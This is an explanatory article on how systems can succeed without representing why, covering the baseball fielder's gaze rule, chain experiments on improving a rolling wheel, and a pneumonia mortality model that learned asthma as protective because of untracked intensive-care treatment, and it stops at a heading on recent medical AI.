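# Strategies that work without the system knowing why, and what explanations can be extracted from AI

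## How a strategy works and why it works: the ball catcher's rule

A system can learn through practice or training to do a task well without containing the facts that explain why its method works. The system may be a person, an animal or an artificial neural network, which is a program of many simple numerical units whose connections engineers adjust by training rather than by hand. Researchers who want explanations from artificial intelligence (AI) therefore have to find out what a system computes and, separately, whether it also contains the reason that the computation works, because they cannot extract a reason that the system does not contain.

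For decades, psychologists have studied how fielders in baseball and cricket run to catch a high ball, a human example of a strategy that works without its user knowing why. It makes a good starting point because the physics is school-level and because fielders, unlike most learned systems, can answer questions about themselves, though their answers don't always help much. In Discover's *Catcher of the Fly*, the veteran David Segui replies "Beats me" when a reporter asks professional outfielders how they know where to run.

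### Deriving the rule

The key quantity is the gaze angle, which is the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height above the fielder's eye divided by the ball's horizontal distance from the fielder. In 1968 Seville Chapman proved that this tangent grows at a constant rate for someone standing where the ball will come down.

The proof takes a few lines. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball start at eye level with horizontal speed v_x and upward speed v_y, while gravity pulls it down with acceleration g. After t seconds:

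height = v_y·t − ½·g·t²

The ball returns to eye level after T = 2·v_y/g seconds. Putting v_y = g·T/2 into the formula turns the height into ½·g·t·(T − t). For a fielder at the landing point, the horizontal distance still separating ball and eye is v_x·(T − t). Divide the height by the distance and the factor (T − t) cancels:

tan(gaze angle) = g·t / (2·v_x)

So the tangent climbs by the same amount, g/(2·v_x), in every second from launch to catch.

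If v_x = 15 m/s, v_y = 20 m/s and g is rounded to 10 m/s², the ball stays up for 4 seconds and lands 60 metres away. The table gives the tangent of the gaze angle for three fielders who stand still: one at the landing point, one 10 metres too near the batter and one 10 metres too far back.

| Time | Height of ball | Too near (50 m) | Landing point (60 m) | Too far (70 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
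| 2 s | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent of the gaze angle rises by a third each second and reaches 1.33 at the catch, when the fielder is looking up at about 53 degrees. The angle itself rises more and more slowly, by 18 degrees in the first second and 8 in the last, but it keeps rising even in the last two seconds, while the ball is falling. For a fielder at 50 metres, the tangent rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead after 3.3 seconds. At 70 metres, the tangent rises more and more slowly, starts to fall just before three seconds, and the ball lands 10 metres in front of the fielder.

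The catcher can therefore run so that the tangent keeps growing at a steady rate, moving back if its growth speeds up and forward if it slows. Psychologists call this rule optical acceleration cancellation.

The derivation above applies to a fielder who stands still. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, give a further argument that a running fielder will meet the ball. Suppose the fielder keeps the tangent growing steadily until the ball is back at eye level. The tangent is then a finite positive number. But the tangent is height divided by distance, and the height is now zero, so the tangent would also be zero unless the distance had shrunk to zero. The fielder must therefore have arrived together with the ball.

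In the numerical example, suppose the fielder at 70 metres watches for one second, then runs so that the tangent keeps growing at the rate it has at that moment. The formula puts this fielder at 67.8 metres after two seconds, 64.1 after three and 60 after four, still running at about 4 m/s as the ball arrives. Calculating the running speed never requires knowing the landing point of 60 metres.

McLeod and Dienes's argument from zero height also avoids two unrealistic assumptions in Chapman's proof. Chapman assumed that the ball follows a parabola, but according to an estimate McLeod and Dienes cite, air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 percent. He also assumed that the fielder runs at a constant speed, which fielders don't do. McLeod and Dienes's argument holds for any steady rate of growth, provided that the fielder can run fast enough to maintain it.

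A simpler rule, holding the gaze angle constant, would also lead the fielder to the ball. But the fielder would have to back away while the ball was climbing, even if it was going to drop in front, and then run forward again. Letting the angle rise avoids this detour. If the angle rises at a constant rate, however, it can pass 90 degrees, meaning the ball has gone overhead. The tangent grows faster and faster as the angle nears 90 degrees, so a fielder who keeps the tangent growing at a constant rate automatically slows the growth of the angle.

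### Do fielders follow it?

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, one of them a professional cricketer. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each man, varying the speed unpredictably so that balls could land up to 10 metres in front of him or behind him. The fielders typically waited about half a second, then ran at whatever speed kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. Of the 42 successful catches in two samples, only three showed an acceleration that differed reliably from zero.

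Fielders with more than a metre or two to cover were still moving when they caught the ball. In a second experiment, the machine sent the ball higher, so it took about four seconds instead of three to come down in much the same area. The fielders used the extra second by running more slowly, whereas someone who knew the landing point would presumably go there and wait. McLeod and Dienes conclude that the rule brings fielders to the right place without giving them its location, though they acknowledge that they did not directly test what the fielders knew.

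The rule does not cover everything a fielder does. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) report in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people judge whether a ball is catchable on some other basis. Researchers also still disagree about how fielders guide their run. A fielder could in principle use the visible angles, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity to predict where and when the ball will land, and keep updating the estimate while running. Under normal gravity, this predictive method and the gaze rule lead to almost the same run.

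To separate the gaze rule from prediction, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, put twelve people in virtual reality and raised or lowered the simulated gravity by 10 percent. They kept the data from eleven people, whose paths changed with gravity in a pattern that a simulation of the gaze rule did not reproduce, even with extra adjustable parameters. A simulation of prediction fitted better. It used a weighted average of the Earth's gravity (about 19 percent) and the scene's gravity (about 81 percent).

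This is serious evidence against the pure gaze rule, though it comes from short runs (the ball always landed 3 metres from the starting point), with no air resistance and a ball that vanished for the last tenth of its flight. A good fit from an equation containing g also doesn't prove that the catcher's brain represents g. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating gravity as a constraint on what vision can achieve, not as something the brain explicitly represents. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) find that a catcher who plans optimally under uncertainty will move in ways that look like simple reactive rules. Filming more ordinary catches may therefore not reveal which computation produced them.

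### What catchers believe about their own gaze

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked eighteen adults who rated themselves above average at ball games to imagine a ball coming from 20 metres away and explain how they would know whether to stay, come forward or go back. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the gaze angle, but he worked it out on the spot and got its use wrong. The others either credited "experience" but couldn't say what it had taught them, or said they watched for the highest point of the flight and judged from its position.

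That second account cannot be right, because fielders set off in the correct direction before the ball reaches its highest point. Nor does anything look different at that point to a person watching the ball approach, because their gaze keeps rising smoothly. Reed and colleagues suspect that people imagine the flight from the side, as in a diagram, where the peak is easy to see.

The question may have been too open, so the researchers explained the gaze angle to 24 students, using a rocket and a parachutist as examples. They then asked how the angle would change if a ball thrown gently from 8 metres fell short, was caught low, at eye level or high, or flew overhead. Three judges scored the descriptions. Average accuracy ranged from 98 percent for the easiest case to 28 percent for the ball caught at eye level, which is the case a fielder tries to bring about. For that ball, most students said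 that the gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident about this answer as about their correct ones, and the skilled players did no better than the rest.

In the last experiment, nine students caught balls while attending to their gaze. Right after each throw, they picked one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved, and a camera recorded the actual movement. In each student's catch nearest to eye level, the gaze rose throughout at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description, six chose "up and then remaining constant", and two chose a description in which the gaze dropped sharply at the last moment.

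Nine people is a small sample, and "up and then remaining constant" is close to correct if the final rise was too slow to notice. Reed and colleagues reply that fielders in earlier studies controlled this change at steeper angles, where it would be harder to detect. They also acknowledge that better questioning drew out somewhat more accurate answers. Average accuracy for the eye-level ball was 0.53 just after a catch, compared with 0.28 in the imagined version, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

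Another objection is that these people may steer by some other variable that happens to move with the gaze angle. Reed and colleagues answer that any such variable would be so closely tied to the angle that a person conscious of it could easily work out what the angle did. The work on altered gravity gives the objection more weight than it had in 2010. Whatever the true mechanism is, some people confidently reported that their gaze had come down when it had gone up. A fielder who acted on that belief, running so that their gaze rose and then fell, would never catch the ball.

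### The terms, applied to the catcher

A mechanism is the computation inside a system that produces its output. In the fielder, it is whatever turns the changing view of the ball into a running speed, and the gaze rule is a well-tested but disputed description of it. The reason for success is the set of facts about the world that make a mechanism work well. For the gaze rule, these include a fact of geometry and a fact of physics. If the tangent is still positive when the ball's height reaches zero, the distance between fielder and ball must also be zero. And balls usually fly in arcs smooth enough for a human runner to keep the tangent steady. The rule works whether or not the fielder represents these facts.

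A heuristic is a rule that usually gives a good result in its normal setting without computing the full solution or representing why it works. It can fail when the setting changes. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes towering hits whose paths form cusps and loops near the top, and which give even professionals trouble. These hits are an example of distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it has to work. A person who knows that the gaze rule works partly because the ball usually follows a smooth arc can predict the trouble, while a person who knows only the rule discovers it while running.

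Foresight of that kind needs a causal model, which represents what would happen if something were different, not only what tends to occur together. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Hours would help predict grades, but the pattern would be a poor reason to tell a struggling student to work less, since aptitude probably affects both hours and grades.

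*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) formally defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. To answer a what-if question, we replace a function with a fixed value and run the model again. We can do this with the equations of flight. If we set g to 5 instead of 10 in the example above, the ball stays up for 8 seconds and lands 120 metres away, where a waiting fielder sees the tangent rise by 1/6 each second. The rate is lower but still constant, so the gaze rule would also work on a planet with half the gravity, which a record of catches made on Earth does not show.

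A world model is an internal representation of the state of an environment and how it changes. The predictive fielder described by Aguado and López-Moliner would have a small world model if the quantities in their equations have counterparts in the brain.

With these terms one can separate three requests that people tend to run together when they ask for an explanation:

- describe the mechanism;
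- say why the mechanism succeeds;
- have the system itself state either of these.

Films and measurements of catchers reveal much of the mechanism, which is how the strategy works. The reason it works takes a page of algebra, and writing it doesn't require consulting a fielder. Asking the fielder produces a self-report, which is what a system says, when asked, about how or why it produced an output. An explanation is faithful if it matches the mechanism that produced the output. The fielder's story about the highest point of the flight is a sincere but unfaithful self-report. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, also give self-reports, and those need the same check against the mechanism.

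The two gaps in the catcher's knowledge are of different kinds. The catcher's nervous system evidently contains information about the rising gaze, because that information guides the run or at least correlates with whatever does. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that a system uses internally but does not state in its outputs. Better questions or instruments might reveal it. But the catcher may have no information at all about the geometry that makes the rule work, in which case no instrument could find it there.

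Researchers study artificial networks with two main kinds of tools. The first is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's internal activations, which are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. To test whether a ball-catching network represents the landing point, researchers could record its activations over thousands of throws and train a probe to predict the landing point from them. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the landing point. But the network may not use that information, because the quantity it does use could be correlated with the landing point.

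An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation, made to test whether the system's behavior depends on it. Altering gravity in virtual reality was an intervention on the input. In activation patching, researchers give one group of units inside a network the values it would have had on a different input, then check whether the output changes accordingly. If patching in the activity from a longer throw makes the simulated fielder run back, those units help control where the fielder runs.

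### Selection by results

Most modern networks acquire their mechanisms through gradient descent. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers run the network on examples and compute a loss, one number that measures how far its outputs fall from the desired ones. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the training program moves every weight a small step the other way:

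new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The program repeats this many times. In this basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs. If one network contains the equations of motion and another contains only the gaze rule, but both give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same loss. Training therefore does not directly require the network to store a reason. The network may still come to store one if the examples vary so much that representing gravity, for instance, improves the outputs. How often that happens, and whether broad competence makes it unavoidable, is disputed.

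Other forms of learning from results share this feature. Lange and Kording call model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its actions according to the rewards that follow, a prime example of adaptive behaviour without an explicit internal model. *Catching a Baseball* (Das and Das, 1994) applied reinforcement learning to the fielder's problem, using a neural network. The acceleration of the tangent was a strong cue early in the flight and important for learning, but later the ball's velocity perpendicular to the fielder was a better guide to the landing point. The trained network coped with new situations and behaved in some respects like an experienced fielder. Selection by results can also work across generations of people, if each generation copies the best of the previous one.

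Reed and colleagues describe a network in which selection produced the same rule that people use. In 2003 McLeod and Maass built a population of simple networks that took in the changing gaze angle and put out a forward or backward acceleration. They kept the networks that came closest to the ball, mixed their structures at random to make the next generation, and repeated the process. After about 50 rounds they had a network that reliably met the ball by running at a speed that kept its gaze angle rising at a decreasing rate.

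Reed and colleagues suppose that people store the rule similarly, in the strengths of connections between nerve cells, and cannot report it because speech needs concepts and connection strengths are not concepts. The artificial network is easier to study than a brain because a researcher can read all its weights. A complete reading ought to recover the rule, but the researcher would still have to do the geometry to learn why the rule leads to the ball.

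## Improving a wheel without understanding it

People made good bows, kayaks and houses long before anyone could write down the physics behind them. Anthropologists disagree about how they learned to do this. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, humans reason about cause and effect unusually well and used that ability to design good tools. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, people mostly copied what had worked and kept the occasional change that helped, which over many generations produced tools that no individual could have designed or fully explained.

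Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested the cultural hypothesis in a laboratory in Lille, using a wheel that rolls down a sloping track about a metre long (*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, 2019).

### The wheel and the chains

The wheel has four spokes at right angles, and each spoke carries a weight of about 100 grams. Each weight has 12 possible positions, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Participants chose an arrangement with sliders on a computer. An experimenter then moved the real weights and released the wheel, and the computer displayed its speed.

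Two physical factors determine the speed. One is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the wheel resists a change in its spin. Each weight contributes its mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the axle. The innermost position is 6.5 cm from the centre and the outermost about 37 cm, so moving a weight all the way out multiplies its contribution by about 33. A balanced wheel gains the same energy from rolling down the track wherever its weights are, but it spins more slowly with that energy if its moment of inertia is larger, so placing the weights near the axle makes the wheel faster.

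The other factor is the position of the centre of mass. If the top weight sits farther out than the bottom one, the centre of mass starts above the axle and drops as the wheel turns, which releases extra energy. A weight farther out on the downhill side also helps start the wheel turning. But moving any weight outwards increases the moment of inertia, so the best wheels are compact and slightly lopsided. If the centre of mass is too far towards the uphill side, the wheel doesn't descend at all.

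The researchers put 70 students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Payment depended partly on how well the next student did, so everyone had a reason to pass on good wheels.

After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

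The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the run, and the fifth students' averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so four handovers had closed more than 70 percent of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. Average test scores were 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

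Random guessing among three answers would score 3.3, so the students knew something about the wheel. But those late in the chain knew no more than those at the start. The estimated change in score was −0.04 points per generation, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.25. At the top of that interval, the fifth student would get one more answer right than the first, so the data do not exclude a small gain. A background in physics or engineering made no difference to the scores.

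A chain of students can improve the wheel this way because comparing two speeds takes much less knowledge than predicting them. A student who inherits two arrangements can keep the faster one, change it, and undo the change if the wheel gets slower. Successful changes then accumulate, even if the students who made them were wrong about why they helped or had no idea.

### What the written theories did

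In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Wheel speed rose at a similar rate to before. Understanding again barely changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than the last students in the chains without theories.

Fifty-six students inherited a theory, of which 15 correctly described only the effect of inertia, 17 only that of the centre of mass, 6 both and 18 neither. Students who inherited an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students who had no theory on the test pairs about inertia, and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a centre-of-mass theory pushed the top and right weights far out, and their test results showed the opposite pattern.

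Students who received a correct theory about one factor thus tended to know less about the other, probably because a student who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an off-centre weight does. The researchers checked this explanation by looking again at the students who had received no theory. Those who had built only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass, while those who had built only unbalanced wheels understood the centre of mass better.

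This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small. The recipients had also inherited two wheels from the theory's writer. Someone who wrote about inertia had probably built compact wheels, so the wheels may have narrowed the next student's choices as much as the theory did. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex describes the result as getting "stuck with a partially correct solution". With only two factors, the gain on one offset the loss on the other. Derex and colleagues expect the losses to outweigh the gains for a tool such as a bow, where many factors interact.

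Even the six theories that covered both factors did not have to explain why the design worked. The researchers counted a theory as correct about inertia if it put the weights close to the axle. Such a theory is a small causal model, because it predicts what will happen if someone moves a weight. Explaining the effect in terms of energy is a further step.

### How much did the students understand?

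Olivier Morin, who studies cultural transmission and took no part in the experiment, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as none, and that "learners do not tinker at random". The Lille data support this, as students' wheels tended to have a centre of mass at the axle or towards the top right, where it helps. Derex and colleagues accept that good intuitions helped the chains improve faster, though they cannot tell whether these came from an inborn sense of physics, everyday experience or school.

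In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd reply to a related criticism by the psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud. Derex and Boyd write that a design can improve without the people who work on it understanding it any better, and that they never claimed reasoning plays no role. The Lille scores support this claim about design, but not the stronger claim that no understanding is needed.

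Osiurak's group in Lyon also questioned the scores. Each of the ten questions had three possible answers, and one of them, "no difference", was never correct. A student who expected the three answers to be equally common would choose it about a third of the time and be wrong each time. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the group built a copy of the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group with no experience of the wheel.

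Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) report in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* that this time understanding rose along with speed. They conclude that people need technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, to acquire and improve technology.

The flaw in the original test probably lowered scores in every generation. That would make a real rise harder to detect but would not by itself flatten it. Still, the Lyon result is good evidence that scores do not always stay flat. It does not show whether better understanding produced the faster wheels or working with faster wheels improved understanding.

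A third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants, had mixed results (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). It used the ten original pairs without the "no difference" option. Test scores rose slightly over the generations but did not correlate with wheel speed. The researchers also graded each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. These grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories.

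Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measures the wrong skill, since participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing pictures of them. This criticism is fair, but theory grades are also an imperfect measure. A person who inherits two fast wheels can describe what they have in common, so better theories may result from better wheels. Grades also fell in the fifth generation, which the researchers attribute to poor motivation, because those participants knew nobody would read what they wrote.

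### Taking the physics away

An experimenter can make understanding impossible instead of measuring it more accurately. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this in two online experiments with 900 people in total, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. Each experiment had three conditions, and each condition had 30 chains of five people.

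In one condition, participants adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In another, they moved four sliders without knowing that these stood for anything, but received the payoffs the wheel would have earned. In the last, the researchers assigned the payoffs to slider settings at random. Each setting's payoff stayed the same within a chain, but participants couldn't use it to predict the payoff of any other setting.

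Payoffs could reach 40 pence per trial, and the average rose in all three conditions:

| What participants worked with | Gain per generation, first experiment | Gain per generation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Visible wheel | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| Sliders with random payoffs | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |

The last row is the clearest evidence that selection can improve a design without anyone understanding it, because random payoffs have no pattern to understand. The chain improves in the same way that someone who draws numbered tickets from a box and always keeps the highest ends up with a better ticket after more draws.

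People still do better when the payoffs follow a pattern. In the first experiment, people using sliders earned about 11 pence more per trial when the payoffs came from the wheel than when they were random. Part of this lead was luck, because many people began with symmetrical settings, and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the advantage of symmetry by doubling one weight and rewarding the slowest wheel that still descended. The lead shrank to about 4 pence, and most of it arose in the first three generations. After that, the most promising settings were close to ones that kept the wheel from rolling, so a rough idea of what worked was no longer precise enough.

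These results support Morin's point that people do not search blindly. They give less support to the Lyon group's emphasis on reasoning about physical objects, since people who saw the wheel earned no more than people who saw only sliders with the same payoffs. But Saral and colleagues acknowledge that their task involves tuning an existing design, and that inventing a new one may take more reasoning.

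Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. *Cultural evolution* (2021), an article in Current Biology, discusses this evidence, which comes from a study of what hunters among the Hadza, one of the last foraging populations, know about the mechanics of their bows.

### How far a trained network resembles the chain

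Training a network by gradient descent also improves a design based on its results. Neither the training program nor the engineers need an explanation of why a change helps the network deal with the world. Like the fifth student, the engineers may end up with a design that works and not know why.

A student tries one arrangement and measures one speed, whereas gradient descent calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss. In this respect, training is closer to the chains that had a pattern to follow than to those with random payoffs.

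The wheel cannot represent anything, so any understanding in the experiment was in the students' heads. The researchers could assess it only through a short test and a written theory, which is partly why three laboratories still disagree about how much the students understood. A network does its own computing and may contain a representation of its environment, so an explanation could be in the network itself. Researchers can inspect the whole network, and if one test turns out to be flawed, they can run a better one on exactly the same network. They cannot do this with a student who has since learned more or forgotten.

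Full access does not guarantee an explanation, though. Every student could see all four numbers that make up the wheel's adjustable design, but most still wrote incomplete or wrong theories.

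## A pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

Some trained models are almost as easy to read as the wheel's four slider settings. In the 1990s, this let researchers catch a dangerous rule in a medical model before any doctor used it. They were working on a large American project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model contained the rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case and reports the same rule in a newer model.

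### The patients and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 adults whose stays at 78 hospitals in 23 US states ended between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11 percent of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables that they knew or suspected to be linked to death, including age, asthma, breathing rate and blood test results. All 46 came from the review each hospital made when it admitted the patient.

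The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Seven of the eight could pick out a low-risk tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, of whom no more than two died.

Caruana and colleagues later compared newer methods on the same patients, split into the same training and test sets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

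| Model | How it combines the variables | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Fixed weights, added up | 0.843 |
| Random forests | Average of many decision trees | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | Sum of many small models, each correcting the ones before | 0.849 |
| Generalised additive model | One curve per variable, added up | 0.854 |
| Generalised additive model with pairs | The same, plus terms for pairs of variables | 0.858 |

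The differences are small, but the two additive models, which people can read, lost no accuracy to the two that they can't.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On another of its datasets, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The asthma rule turned up in a less accurate model made of if-then rules, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma variable, but they had no way to tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could find the weight responsible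 and change it.

### A correct prediction that would kill people

The rule described a real pattern. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana and colleagues state this as fact but give no figures. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, says only that earlier and more intensive care could be the cause.

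An invented example shows how the rule can be accurate but deadly to follow. A hospital treats 100 pneumonia patients with asthma, all in intensive care, and 900 without asthma, all on an ordinary ward. Five of the patients with asthma die, as do 90 of those without it. The table gives the death rate each group would have in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. The hospital's records contain only the two rates in bold.

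| Invented patients | At home | Ordinary ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 30% | 15% | **5%** |
| 900 without asthma | 12% | **10%** | 3% |

A model trained on these records will predict a 5 percent risk for patients with asthma and 10 percent for the others. Both predictions are correct, and they will stay correct for next year's patients if the doctors keep treating each group the same way. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home and picks the group with the lower predicted risk, 30 of the 100 patients with asthma will die instead of 5. Asthma raises the risk in every column of the table, but the records don't show this because each group appears in only one column.

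Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails here. They needed it because their data covered only hospital patients, which they acknowledged was not ideal.

### Reading the whole model

A generalised additive model computes a patient's risk as a sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(breathing rate) + …

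The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. Each f is a curve that the training program fits to the data and that a doctor can view as a graph. For a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, the curve is just two values. In the invented hospital, a risk of 10 percent corresponds to log-odds of −2.20 and 5 percent to −2.94, so asthma lowers the sum by about 0.75.

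The most accurate model in the comparison also has ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, which the researchers draw as coloured maps, bringing the total to 56 graphs. Looking through them shows everything the model does with asthma, whereas in a language model researchers first have to search for circuits, the groups of units that together carry out a computation.

The mechanism of the pneumonia model is therefore completely known, but the reason for its success is missing because treatment was not one of the 46 variables. No inspection of the model could recover that reason. Imagine a second invented hospital where asthma really does protect people, so that patients with asthma have a 5 percent death rate and the others a 10 percent death rate, wherever they are treated. If this hospital also puts patients with asthma in intensive care and the others on a ward, its records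 can be identical to those of the first hospital, and the same training program will then produce an identical model. Sending the patients with asthma home would cause 25 extra deaths in the first hospital and none in the second, but someone with only the model could not tell which hospital it came from.

More records of the same kind would not help either. Cooper and colleagues retrained their neural network on samples of different sizes and found little improvement beyond about 3,000 patients.

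### Shortcuts and confounding

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no causal link to it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces such cues to confounders, which are factors that influence two things and so make them vary together. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, a 2025 paper on detecting shortcuts, gives the example of networks meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but that had picked up which hospital system took the scan. The hospital affects how the image looks, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

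The asthma rule reflected a causal link, because asthma led doctors to give treatment that lowered the death rate. The link lasted only as long as they kept giving that treatment, and using the model to send patients home would have broken it. Confounding becomes a problem when someone uses the records to estimate how well intensive care works. In the first invented hospital, patients in intensive care die half as often as patients on the ward (5 percent against 10). But for people with asthma, intensive care cuts the death rate by two thirds, from 15 percent to 5. The raw comparison understates this benefit because asthma both sends people to intensive care and makes them more likely to die.

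The pneumonia model also differs from models that have the relevant information but don't use it. A chest X-ray shows the lungs, for example, but a network may rely on features produced by the scanner instead. Researchers can detect this by altering the input. *Mask of Truth* compares how well networks perform when different parts of a medical image are covered. For chest X-rays, the results gave strong evidence that the networks could use irrelevant regions. For eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, accuracy alone didn't reveal a shortcut. A method that highlights influential pixels wasn't conclusive either, since a network can use the right region but the wrong feature within it.

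If tests like these expose a shortcut, developers can try to train the network to use the evidence it has been ignoring. They cannot do that with the pneumonia model until someone collects the missing variable.

### When reading the model is enough

Inspection and background knowledge are sometimes enough to explain an odd pattern in a model. The pneumonia model's graph for heart rate is oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient in the records has a heart rate in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

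Medical knowledge was also enough to block the asthma rule. An expert who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can set the model's asthma term to zero or make it positive. *Interpretability, Then What?* gives patients with asthma an average risk and calls this a conservative edit, since their true risk may well be higher. Neither the model nor the expert's general knowledge shows how much higher it is.

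For other terms, even the direction of the error is unclear. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspect the same cause as for asthma, but want further investigation before anyone edits those terms. The predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, for example through changes in health insurance, and the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Either jump could also be an accident of the data, and the graph doesn't show which explanation is right.

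One possible remedy is to record the missing variable. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining would probably reveal that asthma by itself raises the risk. This works only if some patients with asthma received ordinary care, or some patients without asthma received intensive care. In the invented hospital neither happened, so a column for treatment would repeat the column for asthma. A model that assigned +0.46 to asthma and −1.21 to intensive care would be close to the truth, but one that assigned −0.75 to asthma and 0 to intensive care would fit the records equally well.

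Data from a wider range of patients can separate the two effects. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 people, some treated in hospital and some at home. The researchers also broadened the outcome that the models had to predict to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock, as well as death. They did this because doctors consider more than the risk of death when they decide where to treat someone. The change also weakens the asthma problem, since a patient whom intensive care saves from respiratory failure is no longer counted as having a good outcome, although a patient admitted purely as a precaution still would be.

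The clearest evidence would come from assigning patients at random to hospital or home, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this in 1997 as unethical because it would leave some severely ill people at home. They proposed randomising doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model and comparing how the two groups' patients fared. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar trial.

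They also show why monitoring a model's accuracy after its introduction is a poor substitute. In the invented hospital, monitoring would reveal the problem, but only after the deaths, because 30 percent of the patients sent home would die instead of the predicted 5. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' own hypothetical example, monitoring doesn't reveal the harm at all. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond better to radiation. They now die even sooner, so the model separates the two groups better than before.

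### Shortcuts in recent medical AI

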